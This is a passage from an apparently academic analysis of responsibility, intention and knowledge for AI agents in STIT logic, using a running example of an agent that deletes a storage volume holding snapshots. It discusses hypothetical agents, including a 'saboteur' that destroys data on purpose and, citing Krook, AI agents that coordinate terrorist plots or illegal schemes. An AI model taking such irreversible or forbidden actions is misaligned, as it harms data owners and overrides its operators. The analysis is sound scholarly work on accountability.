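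Broersen also uses these probabilities to define an attempt, a notion he introduced in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*. An agent attempts φ if none of its other options has a higher chance of φ and at least one has a lower chance. An attempt can fail, which is an advantage over defining action as guaranteeing an outcome. But under this definition, a attempts j when it deletes the volume, since its other options give j no chance, even though the natural guess was that a merely took a risk with the job. Broersen avoids this result in a model of drunk driving by giving the driver another option with a higher chance of hitting someone. Agent a has no such option, so this definition of an attempt cannot replace purpose.

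### Practical certainty as a threshold

We can define the *Model Penal Code*'s phrase "practically certain" in Broersen's notation. The Code does not give a number, so we have to choose one just below 1, say 0.99. We then say that agent a is practically certain of φ when [a≥0.99]φ is true. By this definition, an agent that knows its delete command fails once in a million runs is practically certain that the snapshots will be lost.

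The definition has a cost. If a knows φ and knows ψ, it also knows that both are true, but practical certainty doesn't work this way. Suppose the volume holds payroll snapshots and customer snapshots. Each set has a 1% chance of surviving the deletion, and they never both survive. Then a is practically certain to destroy the payroll snapshots and practically certain to destroy the customer snapshots. But the chance of destroying both is only 98%, so a is not practically certain to do that. One of Broersen's axioms gives the general bound:

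([a≥c]φ ∧ [a≥k]ψ) → [a≥c+k−1](φ ∧ ψ), if c + k > 1

The gap grows with the number of outcomes. If agent a tries to delete 100 files and each attempt independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37%. With a higher threshold, it takes more files to produce the problem, but only a threshold of 1 removes it. The lottery paradox is a version of this problem, in which one can be nearly certain that any given ticket will lose while knowing that one of them will win.

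This matters less for judging fault than for a theory of knowledge. The Code grades each element of an offence separately, so a can have knowingly destroyed each set of snapshots. If a rule concerns the loss of all copies together, we should calculate the probability of that outcome directly rather than infer it from the separate verdicts.

### Whose probability counts

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probability of a restore. Broersen distinguishes what is objectively likely, what the agent believes, and the risk that a "normal" person would be taking. He considers the relation between the last two essential for legal judgement but leaves its analysis to later research. The table shows how the three might differ, with a careful operator as the normal person.

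| Restores actually start with probability | a's estimate | Careful operator's estimate | What a's deletion resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | recklessness |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | negligence |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | no fault: nobody had reason to expect a restore |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | willingness to take a risk that was hardly there |

The first two rows show the difference between recklessness and negligence. In both, the danger was real and a careful operator would have noticed it, but agent a noticed it only in the first. The last row is harder to classify. A prohibition based on a's own beliefs would count this deletion as a breach, but recklessness under the Code requires disregarding a substantial risk, which suggests that the risk must be real.

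Even the objective probability can be unclear. Restores might start in one minute out of ten overall, but in nine out of ten after a disk error. An investigator has to decide which figure applies at m.

In the logic of Gladyshev and colleagues, the model specifies the probabilities and K_a determines what a knows about them. But their tests require a to have known that another option was safe, not that its own choice was dangerous. The uninformed a knows that deleting logs destroys no snapshots, but does not know what is on the volume. If it deletes the volume at m, it is responsible for the risk to the snapshots under all three tests. This seems right for negligence but not for recklessness. For recklessness, we can add the clause YK_a[a:D](Pr(φ) ≥ r) to the safest-option test, using the same r. The clause means that a knew, before acting, that deleting the volume carried a risk of at least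 r.

### When a risk is worth taking

None of the tests represents the Code's requirement that a reckless agent's risk be unjustifiable, because they leave out an action's benefits. Waiting, for example, carries no risk to the snapshots but leaves the disk full.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2021) combines probabilities with Horty's values for histories. An option's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent ought to see to φ if φ is true throughout every option with the highest expected utility, and throughout the counterparts of those options at the moments the agent can't tell apart from the current one.

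This gives the expected answer in the miners case. If the rescuers think each shaft equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so they ought to block neither. It also applies to the volume that a can delete slightly faster than the logs. If a thinks there is a 30% chance that the volume holds snapshots, deleting it has expected utility 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, against 10 for deleting the logs, so a ought to delete the logs. If a could not delete the logs and waiting was worth 5, the same 30% risk would be worth taking, so whether a risk is justifiable depends on the agent's alternatives.

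Ramírez Abarca and Broersen apply their definition to an anaesthetist, in an example inspired by the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic kills a patient who has eaten recently. This patient ate an hour ago, but his chart contains a mistake, and the anaesthetist thinks it 90% likely that his stomach is empty. Anaesthetising him safely is worth 1, withholding the anaesthetic is worth 0, and killing him is worth −1. Giving the anaesthetic has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so subjectively she ought to give it, although objectively she ought not to. They regard her subjective obligation, together with her ignorance, as a good reason to excuse her.

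The excuse depends heavily on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. In the example, the patient's death is only as bad as a safe anaesthetic is good. If the death were more than nine times as bad, giving the anaesthetic would have a negative expected utility and she ought to withhold it. A 10% chance of killing someone seems a serious reason to check the chart again. The definition also doesn't test whether her 90% confidence was reasonable, so it can show that she acted sensibly on her beliefs but not that she formed them carefully.

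### Whether luck should matter

Broersen uses an example about drunk driving to discuss moral luck, the idea that chance outcomes can affect how blameworthy someone is. Two men each drink ten beers and drive home very carefully, knowing that this is risky. After a kilometre, the police stop the first man, measure a blood alcohol level of 0.15% and fine him €300. At the same point the second man, whose blood alcohol level is the same, hits and kills someone crossing the road, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

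He argues that moral luck of this kind does not exist. The two men made the same choice and took the same risk, so they are morally equal, and only the law treats them differently. He expresses the difference with the violation constant:

- Moral prohibition: □([a≥k]φ → [a]V)
- Legal prohibition: □([a≥k]φ → [a](φ → V))

Under the moral version, taking a risk of at least k is already a violation, while under the legal version the violation occurs only if the harm does. Broersen shortens the legal formula to □([a]φ → [a]V) and claims that this is equivalent to the longer one, but it is not. The driver in his model thinks he has a 10% chance of hitting someone but does not guarantee it, so the shorter formula wouldn't apply to him even after a fatal accident.

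All three tests from Gladyshev and colleagues agree with the moral version. If a deletes the volume and no restore happens to start, a has taken the same risk as on DR. An operator deciding whether to let the agent run again should treat the two cases alike, although only one of them results in a failed job.

Broersen explains in two ways why the law treats the cases differently. The first is that the law regulates a whole society, and a €300 fine after a death would send the wrong signal. He admits that this makes some punishment a form of scapegoating. The second is that courts can never be sure that two people took the same risk, so a worse outcome makes them suspect a greater risk.

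That suspicion can be rational. Suppose an investigator thinks the probability of a restore starting is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. A single failed job is 100 times more likely if the probability is 0.1, so after seeing one, the investigator should be about 99% confident that it is 0.1. The outcome affects the verdict only as evidence about the risk, and it matters less when there is better evidence, such as the scheduler's own timetable or the drivers' blood tests.

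Thomas Nagel argued that denying luck in outcomes only moves the problem elsewhere, since people don't fully control their character or the situations they face either. Broersen accepts this point but sets luck in character and circumstances aside. Such luck is easy to find among programs. For example, two copies of the same agent may be equally willing to delete a volume without checking it, but only one may encounter a volume with an ambiguous label.

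## Intention: telling a goal from a known side effect

Two copies of agent a can know the same facts and take the same risks but want different things. One deletes the volume to free space and accepts that the snapshots will be lost. The other deletes it to destroy the snapshots. K_a[a]s is true of both, so we cannot distinguish them using only the operators for choice and knowledge. Logicians therefore add an intention operator, I_aφ, which means that a has a present intention whose fulfilment would make φ true.

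The side-effect problem arises for any such operator. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people who intend an action usually don't intend all of its consequences, or even all the consequences they expect. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the standard example in 1990. A man who has never heard of anaesthetics goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, believing it is bound to hurt. He is willing to put up with the pain but would deny that he intends it. A good operator must therefore allow I_a f, K_a[a]s and ¬I_a s to be true together.

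### Intentions as sets of possibilities

*A Stit Logic of Intentionality* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2023) defines I_a for present-directed intentions, which an agent has at the moment of acting, just before it chooses. The definition starts from every moment-history pair that agent a considered possible before choosing, meaning all the pairs at every moment a cannot rule out. For the informed agent, which has read the volume's contents but not the scheduler's queue, these are the six pairs at m.

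An intention is a non-empty set of these pairs, and the pairs in it are the ones that would fulfil it. An agent can have several intentions, and the collection must obey four rules:

- It contains the set of all the pairs that a considered possible.
- The union of any sets in the collection is also in the collection.
- Any two sets in the collection overlap, and the overlap is also in the collection.
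- The collection is the same at every pair that a considered possible.

Mathematicians call such a collection, together with the empty set, a topology, and its members open sets. I_aφ is true when a has at least one intention in which φ is true at every pair.

The rule about overlaps prevents a from intending both f and ¬f. Under the last rule, a knows its intentions before it chooses, and they don't depend on which choice it makes. Ramírez Abarca defends this by appealing to the view that anyone who acts for reasons knows their own intentions directly. For a program, the rule implies that the same inputs and stored state always come with the same intentions.

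If there are finitely many pairs, all the overlaps combine into one smallest intention, which we call the core. I_aφ is then true exactly when φ is true throughout the core. The table shows the core for three versions of the informed agent.

| What a is after | Core | I_a f | I_a s | I_a j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | DR, DN, LR, LN | yes | no | no |
| Destroy the snapshots | DR, DN | yes | yes | no |
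| Make the restore job fail | DR | yes | yes | yes |

The logic gives the right result for the agent that wants space. Both D and L would fulfil its intention, and the snapshots survive under L, so it intends f but not s. The result is worse for the agent that wants to destroy the snapshots. That agent may not care about space at all, but space is freed in every open history where the snapshots are destroyed, so the logic implies that it intends f as well.

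Even the first row gives the right answer only if we record a's end and leave out its chosen means. By the time a issues the delete command, it presumably intends to delete the volume, which it does only on DR and DN. If we add that intention, the core shrinks to those two pairs and s becomes intended, although L is still available.

### Intentional action

For a to bring about φ intentionally, it must see to φ and intend to do so. The formula is

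[a]φ ∧ I_a[a]φ

Under DR, the agent that wants space intentionally frees it but does not intentionally destroy the snapshots. The formula contains I_a[a]φ and not just I_aφ because an agent can want an outcome without intending to bring it about itself. Ramírez Abarca's example is a dictator who intends a neighbouring country to be bombed but does not intend to press the button himself.

The formula gives an odd result for the agent that wants the restore job to fail. I_a j is true, but I_a[a]j is false because none of a's choices guarantees the failure. On DR the job fails, as the agent wanted, but by the formula the agent has not intentionally made it fail.

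Bratman raised a different difficulty with a case about video games. Someone plays two games at once, trying to hit a target in each, and knows that the machines are linked so that it's impossible to hit both. The player hits target 1, seemingly intentionally. Since the player was trying just as hard to hit target 2, the player must then have intended to hit both, but those intentions are inconsistent. Ramírez Abarca replies that the player intended only to hit exactly one of the two targets, and so did not intentionally hit target 1. An agent that tries two incompatible fixes at once would likewise intend neither of them, which seems a serious drawback of keeping intentions consistent in this way.

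Broersen proposed an earlier stit account in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) to represent the degrees of intent in criminal law. It distinguishes the choice an agent objectively makes, the choice it knows it is making and the choice it intentionally makes. Broersen also used the combination I_a[a]φ but gave little attention to I_aφ by itself.

Broersen held that intentional action requires knowledge, but in Ramírez Abarca's logic it does not. The agent that deletes an unlabelled volume hoping to destroy the snapshots can therefore destroy them intentionally without knowing it, just as it acts purposely under the *Model Penal Code*. This also matches ordinary judgements. Ramírez Abarca cites a study by Vekony, Mele and Rose (2021) about a basketball player who takes a free throw just as lightning strikes the building, so he never learns that the ball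 went in. Most participants said that he had made the shot intentionally but unknowingly.

### Three formulas for motivational responsibility

The formula for motivational responsibility has changed between publications.

| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022 | I_a[a]φ |
| Ramírez Abarca, first proposal in *Logics of Responsibility* | K_a[a]φ ∧ I_a[a]φ ∧ K_a◇¬[a]φ |
| Ramírez Abarca, *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* | K_a[a]φ ∧ I_a[a]φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ |

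The 2022 formula describes what an agent intends to do, whether or not the agent does it. Since a's intentions don't depend on its choice, the agent that wants space satisfies I_a[a]f even on WR, where it waits and the disk stays full. The later formulas avoid this by requiring that a knowingly sees to φ.

Both formulas also require that a could have acted otherwise, but in different ways. *Logics of Responsibility* requires only that a knew it could refrain from seeing to φ, while the formula in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* requires that a could have knowingly prevented φ. In the case of the two bomb buttons, each agent could have held back but neither could have prevented the explosion, so the second formula clears both agents, even if each pressed its button in order to set off the bomb. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this kind of condition is lenient on blameworthy agents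 and adopts it mainly because it simplifies the relation between actions and omissions.

The two formulas give the same result in the snapshot example. The agent that wants space is motivationally responsible for f, which it could have knowingly prevented by waiting, but not for s.

### What happens without the harmless option

Suppose there are no old logs to delete, so a can only delete the volume or wait. The remaining pairs are DR, DN, WR and WN. Space is freed only on DR and DN, and the snapshots are lost on the same two pairs, so any intention that lies inside f also lies inside s. An agent that wants to free space therefore counts as intending to destroy the snapshots, though its aims have not changed.

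We can prove that this always happens when agent a knows that a side effect is inseparable from its goal. Suppose that I_aφ is true, and that a knew before choosing, whatever it then chose, that φ implies ψ, written □K_a(φ → ψ).

1. Since I_aφ is true, a has an intention U such that φ is true at every pair in U.
2. U contains only pairs that a considered possible before choosing.
3. By □K_a(φ → ψ), φ → ψ is true at all of those pairs.
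4. So ψ is true at every pair in U, and therefore I_aψ is true.

Step 3 uses the uniformity condition from the logic of subjective oughts. The same reasoning applies to I_a[a]φ. If a's choice guarantees φ at a pair in U, it guarantees ψ there too, so a also intends to see to ψ.

The result also holds for risks. Ramírez Abarca defines a motivationally responsible omission with the formula φ ∧ K_a¬[a]¬φ ∧ I_a¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ, which means that φ happened and that a knowingly and intentionally refrained from preventing φ when a could have knowingly prevented it. When D and W are the only options, all four parts are true of the restore job on DR. Deleting the volume never rules out the failure, so an agent that intends to free space also intends not to prevent the failure, even if it has given no thought to the scheduler.

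A remote possibility can also change the verdict. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an automatic backup saves the snapshots while the deletion still frees the space. Then f is true and s is false on some pair. Unless a intends something narrower than freeing space, that pair belongs to the core, so s is no longer intended. Yet a wants the same thing as before and is practically certain that the snapshots will be lost.

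Ramírez Abarca accepts the general result for ideally rational agents. In his version of the dentist example, the patient knows with absolute certainty that every filling hurts, and he doubts that such a patient could intend the filling without intending the pain. But certainty affects what the patient expects, not his goal, which would be fully met even if the filling turned out not to hurt.

The same logic has a stranger consequence, which is that a intends whatever it knew would be true regardless of its choice. It intends that 2 + 2 = 4, for example. Ramírez Abarca removes these cases by defining a deliberative intention:

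I_aᵈφ = I_aφ ∧ ¬□K_aφ

This helps with pain that the patient was going to feel whatever he did, but not with avoidable side effects. Agent a could have kept the snapshots by waiting, so it didn't know beforehand that they would be lost, and I_aᵈs is still true. *A Stit Logic of Intentionality* anticipates, in a note, the criticism that some side effects can be deliberative in this sense.

Ramírez Abarca also points out that the proof fails if agent a merely believes with probability 1 that φ implies ψ. An intention may then include pairs that a can't strictly rule out but assigns probability 0, and ψ may be false at some of them. He regards this as solving the usual versions of the problem, which concern belief. But the verdict then depends on pairs that a treats as irrelevant to its decision.

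### Listing goals separately

The proof works because any outcome that is true in every situation that makes up an intention counts as intended. Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack (1993) instead used neighbourhood semantics, in which an agent can intend φ without intending what follows from φ. In a simple version, we list the sets of situations that agent a aims at, and I_aφ is true only when the set of situations in which φ is true is one of the listed sets.

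An exact match is enough to separate the goal from the side effect when the side effect can also occur without the goal. Suppose that a can only delete the snapshot volume, wait, or delete the snapshots individually without freeing space. The set for s is then larger than the set for f, and a can intend f alone. But if a can only delete the volume or wait, f and s are true on exactly the same pairs, so a cannot intend one without the other. To separate them, the model must also contain situations that a has ruled out, or the operator must be hyperintensional, meaning that it can distinguish between formulas that are true in all the same situations.

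Exact matching has a drawback. An agent that intends to free space and write a report would not automatically intend to free space, because the set for both outcomes together is smaller than the set for f. The modeller has to list every goal separately, so we use the logic more to record intentions we have already decided on than to work out what an agent intends.

### Means and ends

A side effect differs from a means in what it contributes to the agent's plan. Ramírez Abarca sketches a formula for the intention *with which* an agent acts, where B_a means "a believes that":

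I_aᵈψ ∧ □B_a([a]φ → ψ) ∧ [a]φ ∧ I_aᵈ[a]φ

In words, a intended ψ, believed before choosing that seeing to φ would bring ψ with it, and intentionally saw to φ. The end is ψ and the means is φ. With only D and W, however, the formula is also true with φ and ψ swapped, because a conditional can express that two things go together but not which is for the sake of the other. The formula therefore implies both that a destroyed the snapshots with the intention of freeing space and that it freed space with the intention of destroying the snapshots.

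Bratman looked instead at how intentions guide further reasoning and action. Someone who intends an outcome works out how to achieve it, avoids plans that conflict with it and keeps track of whether it is happening. Suppose the deletion frees the space but a hidden copy of the snapshots survives. An agent that wanted the snapshots gone would look for the copy and delete it too, while one that only wanted the space would have no reason to do more. This later behavior distinguishes the two agents even if their choices at m were identical, but representing it requires a model with later moments, at which the plan continues.

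### Would the agent still have done it?

We can also ask directly whether agent a would still have deleted the volume if doing so had not destroyed the snapshots. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes two formal accounts built on such questions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) used influence diagrams, which are causal graphs of an agent's actions, chance events and utilities. They applied their definition to variants of the trolley problem and compared the results with the intentions that survey participants inferred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) adapted the approach to causal models with equations.

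Both accounts assume that the agent maximises its utility. Roughly, the intended outcomes are a smallest set such that the agent's best option would change if it could not obtain them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a related causal definition for AI systems and uses it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

In a simple version of the test, only D and W are available. Suppose one agent values the free space at 10 and the loss of the snapshots at −1, while a saboteur values the space at 0 and the loss at 10. Both value asking the operator and waiting at 1.

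| What deleting the volume would do | Value to the agent that wants space | Value to the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Free space and lose the snapshots | 9 | 10 |
| Lose the snapshots but free no space | −1 | 10 |
| Free space but keep the snapshots | 10 | 0 |

Both agents actually delete the volume. The agent that wants space would wait if the deletion freed no space, but would still delete the volume if the snapshots survived, so it intended f and not s. The saboteur would wait only if the snapshots survived, so it intended s and not f. Here I_a gives the same results for both agents because it covers only what a thought possible. The test distinguishes them because it includes a deletion that a knows to be impossible, one that frees the space and keeps the snapshots.

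The definition refers to sets of outcomes because removing one outcome at a time can miss a goal. Suppose an agent values the space and the loss of the snapshots at 10 each. Either is reason enough to delete the volume, so removing only one doesn't change the agent's choice. Removing both does, so the smallest set that changes the choice contains both f and s.

Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose that a can again delete old logs, and that the agent that wants space also gains 2 because deleting the volume is quicker. Deleting the volume is then worth 11 and deleting the logs 10. Without the gain from speed, deleting the volume would be worth only 9 and the agent would delete the logs, so speed is one of the effects it intended. But if we compare deleting the volume only with waiting, speed makes no difference to the choice and doesn't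 count as intended. Ashton notes that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this comparison explicit by specifying a reference set of alternative actions.

The test also covers results that the agent thinks are unlikely. If an agent values the failure of the restore job at 100 and thinks a restore has a 10% chance of starting, deleting the volume is worth 10 on average. Without the hope of making the job fail, the agent would wait. It therefore intends j, although I_a[a]j is false. Lawyers likewise hold that an assassin intends to kill even if he fires from so far away that he will probably miss. Ashton requires the agent to foresee a result as possible, but not to think it likely.

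These answers assume that we know what agent a values and how it chooses. To find this out for a real program, we would have to change the situation it faces and have it choose again.

### Redescribing the means

The test also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. In the simplest causal model of the example, the job fails when a deletes the volume and b starts a restore. If we keep the snapshots and change nothing else, the job still fails, so s doesn't count as part of the saboteur's plan. In a second model, the job fails because the snapshots are missing, so keeping them makes it succeed, and s is a means to j. The second model is plainly better here, since a restore reads the snapshots.

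Other cases are less clear. The saboteur that wants the job to fail could object that it needed the snapshots to be missing only while the job ran, so by the test their permanent loss was a side effect. Conversely, the agent that wants space needed to erase the storage blocks that held the snapshots, and one could argue that erasing those blocks is the same as losing the snapshots, which would make s a means.

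Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot discussed it in 1967 with the example of explorers trapped in a cave because a companion is stuck in the only exit. If they blow him up with dynamite, they can hardly say that they intended only to break him into pieces and merely foresaw his death.

We can limit such redescriptions by separating two outcomes only where we can describe a realistic situation in which one occurs without the other. With a spare copy on another disk, agent a could erase the blocks without losing the snapshots, so it makes sense to treat that loss as a side effect for the agent that wants space. No comparable situation separates the explorers' two outcomes. But the rule still allows the saboteur's excuse, because data can be temporarily unavailable without being lost. We may still blame the saboteur for the permanent loss, but only because it knew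 about that loss.

### When the law treats a known result as intended

Criminal law can avoid part of this dispute by treating a foreseen result as if the defendant had intended it. Lawyers call this oblique intention, and the standard example is a person who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't want the passengers to die but knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. In England and Wales, a jury in a murder case may find intention on this basis only if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions and the defendant realised it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the bomber kills knowingly, not purposely.

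Ashton turns these legal ideas into definitions for algorithms. An agent *directly* intends a result when it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action may cause it, and aims at it. It *obliquely* intends a side effect when it directly intends something else and is almost certain either that its action will cause the side effect or that the side effect will occur if its plan succeeds.

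The second possibility covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a small chance of exploding, the passengers are unlikely to die, but they almost certainly will if the plan works. In the same way, an agent whose delete command works half the time obliquely intends to lose the snapshots, because whenever the command frees the space it also destroys them. The agent doesn't obliquely intend the restore job to fail, because even if the command frees the space, there is a 90% chance that no restore starts.

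Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful. It allows the aim to be implicit, and an agent has an implicit aim whenever it could have done something less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this on the grounds that courts infer aims from conduct. But agent a could have waited, which was less likely both to destroy the snapshots and to make the restore job fail. By this clause, agent a directly intended both results, and the definition no longer distinguishes intended results from those merely foreseen or risked. It is useful here only if we require an explicit aim.

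The definition of a means has a similar weakness. Ashton counts a result as a means if the action causes it and it is necessary for an intended result. The underlying legal principle is sound. In 1960 an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. But if agent a can only delete the volume or wait, f never occurs without s, so s is "necessary" for f even though s contributes nothing to freeing the space. The definition should also require that preventing s would have prevented f.

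The table compares three tests of whether the agent that wants space intended to lose the snapshots. For I_a, the table uses the version of the model that omits a's intention to delete the volume.

| Options | I_a s | Would keeping the snapshots change a's choice? | Oblique intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete volume, delete logs, wait | no | no | yes |
| Delete volume, wait | yes | no | yes |

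The counterfactual test depends on a's goals and oblique intention depends on what a knows, so neither answer depends on whether the logs were available. Whether I_a holds does depend on the available options, and it doesn't consistently match either notion. We hardly need an intention operator for oblique intention, because once we know that a was pursuing some other goal, K_a[a]s, or practical certainty in place of knowledge, is nearly enough to establish it.

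The legal rule also needs an exception for agents that are trying to prevent the harm they cause. In an example from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, a father throws his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall is virtually certain to cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. Smith argued that the law should not treat the father as intending serious injury, because his purpose was to avoid it.

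## Several agents and the people behind them

Agent a and scheduler b together made the restore job fail, although neither guaranteed the failure alone. Stit logic expresses this with a group operator, [a,b]φ, which is true at m/h when φ is true on every history in both a's choice and b's choice on h. At m/DR, the only such history is DR, so [a,b]j is true there.

A larger group guarantees at least as much as a smaller one, because each extra member can only shrink the set of remaining histories. So [a,b]s is also true, although the scheduler contributed nothing to the loss of the snapshots. To find out who brought about an outcome, an investigator has to find the smallest group that guaranteed it. For the loss of the snapshots, that group is a alone, and for the failed job it is a and b together.

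Neither program knows that they are together making the job fail. Agent a can't see the queue, so it can't rule out DN, where no restore starts. The scheduler can't rule out LR, where a deletes old logs. This ignorance follows from the own-action condition, under which an agent can know that its group guarantees something only if the agent also guarantees it alone. If a knew that [a,b]j, then j would be true on every history in a's choice, and a would guarantee the failure by itself.

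### What a group knows

Logicians define group knowledge in several ways, which give different answers at m/DR.

| Notion | When a group knows φ | Do a and b know that the job will fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | each member knows φ | no |
| Distributed knowledge | the members would know φ if they pooled their information | yes |
| Common knowledge | everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end | no |

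Pooling the two programs' information leaves only the histories that neither can rule out. Agent a's information leaves DR and DN, and b's leaves DR, LR and WR, so together they could work out that DR is the actual history. Common knowledge requires much more. On DR, a cannot rule out DN. If DN were actual, b could not rule out LN, and if LN were actual, a could not rule out LR. Such chains reach all six histories, so while a and b are choosing, they have common knowledge only of what is already settled.

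Gladyshev and colleagues propose basing group fault on what every member knows. They consider distributed knowledge too weak a basis for blame and common knowledge too strong to be applicable. By their basic definition, a group is responsible for φ if φ happened, the group had a joint action that every member knew would prevent φ, and no smaller part of the group had such an action. The members must know what they could have done together, but they needn't know what the others are actually choosing.

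The bomb with two buttons, either of which is enough to detonate it, shows why. Suppose agent c knows this when it presses its button, but agent d doesn't know whether its own button detonates the bomb or disarms it. If distributed knowledge were enough for responsibility, c's knowledge would make the pair responsible, including d. If responsibility required common knowledge, the pair would escape it even when both knew what the buttons did, as long as one was unsure that the other knew. If responsibility requires each agent to know, the pair is not responsible, because d doesn't know. Agent c is still individually at fault because it knew that pressing its button guaranteed the explosion.

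### Outcomes for which no single member answers

A responsible group must be minimal, which excludes bystanders. Otherwise, adding any well-informed program to a responsible group would produce another responsible group. Minimality also means that the group that guaranteed an outcome can differ from the group that failed to prevent it.

| Outcome | Smallest group that guaranteed it | Smallest group that could have prevented it |
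|---|---|---|
| Restore job fails | a and b together | a alone, and also b alone |
| Bomb explodes, both buttons pressed | c alone, and also d alone | c and d together |

In the second row, neither agent could have prevented the explosion alone, so neither is individually responsible for failing to prevent it. If both knew what the buttons did, they are responsible as a pair. The definition does not determine how to divide the blame between them.

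The definition can also be too harsh on groups that had no way to coordinate. Suppose programs c and d each manage a disk with a copy of the same snapshots, and exactly one of them should clear its disk. Both know that "c clears, d keeps" would work, and that the reverse would too. But they can't communicate, and both clear their disks. The pair is responsible by the definition, because there was a joint action that both knew would work. Collective know-how is stricter. It requires common knowledge of which division of tasks the group is to follow, and each member must know how to do its part. The two programs lack this know-how until somebody assigns the tasks.

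### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

In many systems an orchestrating agent assigns the tasks. Suppose orchestrator o must free space on both disks. It tells c to delete the copy on the first disk and d to delete the copy on the second. Each sub-agent knows that another copy exists but not that the other sub-agent has orders to delete it. Let t mean that both copies will be gone. Together c and d guarantee t, and they would know this if they compared instructions, but neither knows it alone.

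The orchestrator o has both plans, so it knows what its sub-agents could learn only by pooling their information. If the sub-agents always carry out their instructions, then once o has issued both instructions, every open history leads to the loss of both copies. K_o[o]t is then true, and the sub-agents did not deliberatively see to anything, because each had only one option. If they can refuse but rarely do, o has not guaranteed t, although o may be practically certain that t will come about.

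This verdict would change if the orchestrator lost the first instruction from its memory before writing the second, since it would then know no more than its sub-agents. It would also change if o sent both plans to a sub-agent that was free to refuse, since that sub-agent could no longer claim ignorance. Under Gladyshev and colleagues' definition, a sub-agent that could have refused is responsible for t even without seeing both plans, because it knew that keeping its own copy would prevent the total loss. To excuse it, we would need the same extra clause we needed for recklessness, which requires the agent to know of the danger.

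Criminal law has a similar excuse for people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people online for physical tasks. An agent planning a terrorist attack might pay one person to buy fertiliser, another to rent storage space and a third to buy tickets to a sports event. Each task is legal, and a person who knows only one of them is an "innocent agent". Responsibility passes to whoever coordinated the crime. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted him, not her, of the murder. If the coordinator is an AI agent, however, responsibility passes to the agent, which no court can convict.

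### Copies of one model

The sub-agents may be copies of one language model, and such copies tend to choose alike. This seems to conflict with independence, which the logic of Gladyshev and colleagues also requires.

But independence concerns what is possible, not what is likely. If two copies agree 99 times in 100, there are still histories on which one deletes its data and the other doesn't. Correlation alone therefore does not violate independence, but it does affect the probabilities. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of misreading an ambiguous label. The chance that both misread it is 1% if their errors are independent but 10% if they always err together. Broersen's probabilistic operator multiplies the probabilities of the other agents' choices, so it would give 1% in both cases.

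Two deterministic copies with identical inputs can't choose differently, so independence fails. The simplest repair is to treat them as one agent that acts in two places. If the copies are separate agents, neither could have prevented the bomb's explosion alone, but a single agent controlling both buttons could have. The single-agent verdict seems right, because neither copy can use the other's press as an excuse when the same program produced both presses.

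A deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output, so one could object that it has no choice. To model it as an agent, we have to treat every command the system would accept as one of the program's options. If we do this for each copy separately, independence holds again, but only because the model includes combinations that never occur. It is usually more reasonable to treat sub-agents with different tasks as separate agents, because their inputs differ.

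### The choice to deploy

The people behind an AI agent are also agents in the model, and they choose earlier. Let p be the company that runs agent a, and let m₀ be a moment before m. At m₀, p can give agent a permission to delete volumes, give it read-only access, or not deploy it. Only the first choice leads to m. Giving permission does not guarantee that the snapshots will be lost, since a can still delete the logs instead. But p could have made sure that a would not destroy the snapshots, so p is responsible in the passive causal sense. The same is true of anyone who deploys an agent that later does harm, so the verdict on p depends mainly on what p knew at m₀.

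| What p does and knows at m₀ | Closest grade of fault for s |
|---|---|
| Orders a to delete the volume, knowing what it holds and that a will obey | knowingly, or purposely if p wants the snapshots gone |
| Gives permission after seeing a delete unchecked volumes in tests | recklessly, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable |
| Gives permission without the tests that any careful company would have run | negligently, if the omission is serious enough |
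| Gives permission after careful tests that found no problem | none |

A company that runs its agent many times also faces a higher risk than a single run carries. If the agent wrongly deletes a volume in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion in 500 runs is over 99%. The company can therefore be practically certain that its agent will destroy somebody's data.

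Knowledge held by a does not automatically count as p's, because K_a[a]s can be true when K_p s is false. Courts face a similar problem with companies, whose employees may each know only part of what happened. Gervais and Nay (2026) write in *The Phantom Agent* that courts convict corporations by aggregating knowledge, which resembles distributed knowledge. According to Krook, English law instead attributes a mental state to a company only if a senior person representing its "controlling mind and will" had it. Neither approach implies that a program's information counts as part of the company's knowledge.

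### From "the agent knew" to "somebody is liable"

K_a[a]s is a claim about a program's options and information. Liability requires a legal person whose conduct and state of mind meet the conditions of an offence or a civil claim. An agent can therefore knowingly destroy the snapshots without any person being at fault. If an uninformed agent makes a mistake, p can be liable because p skipped a test.

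Krook looks for such gaps in criminal law by asking which of four parties would be liable in each of five scenarios. In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The table gives his answers.

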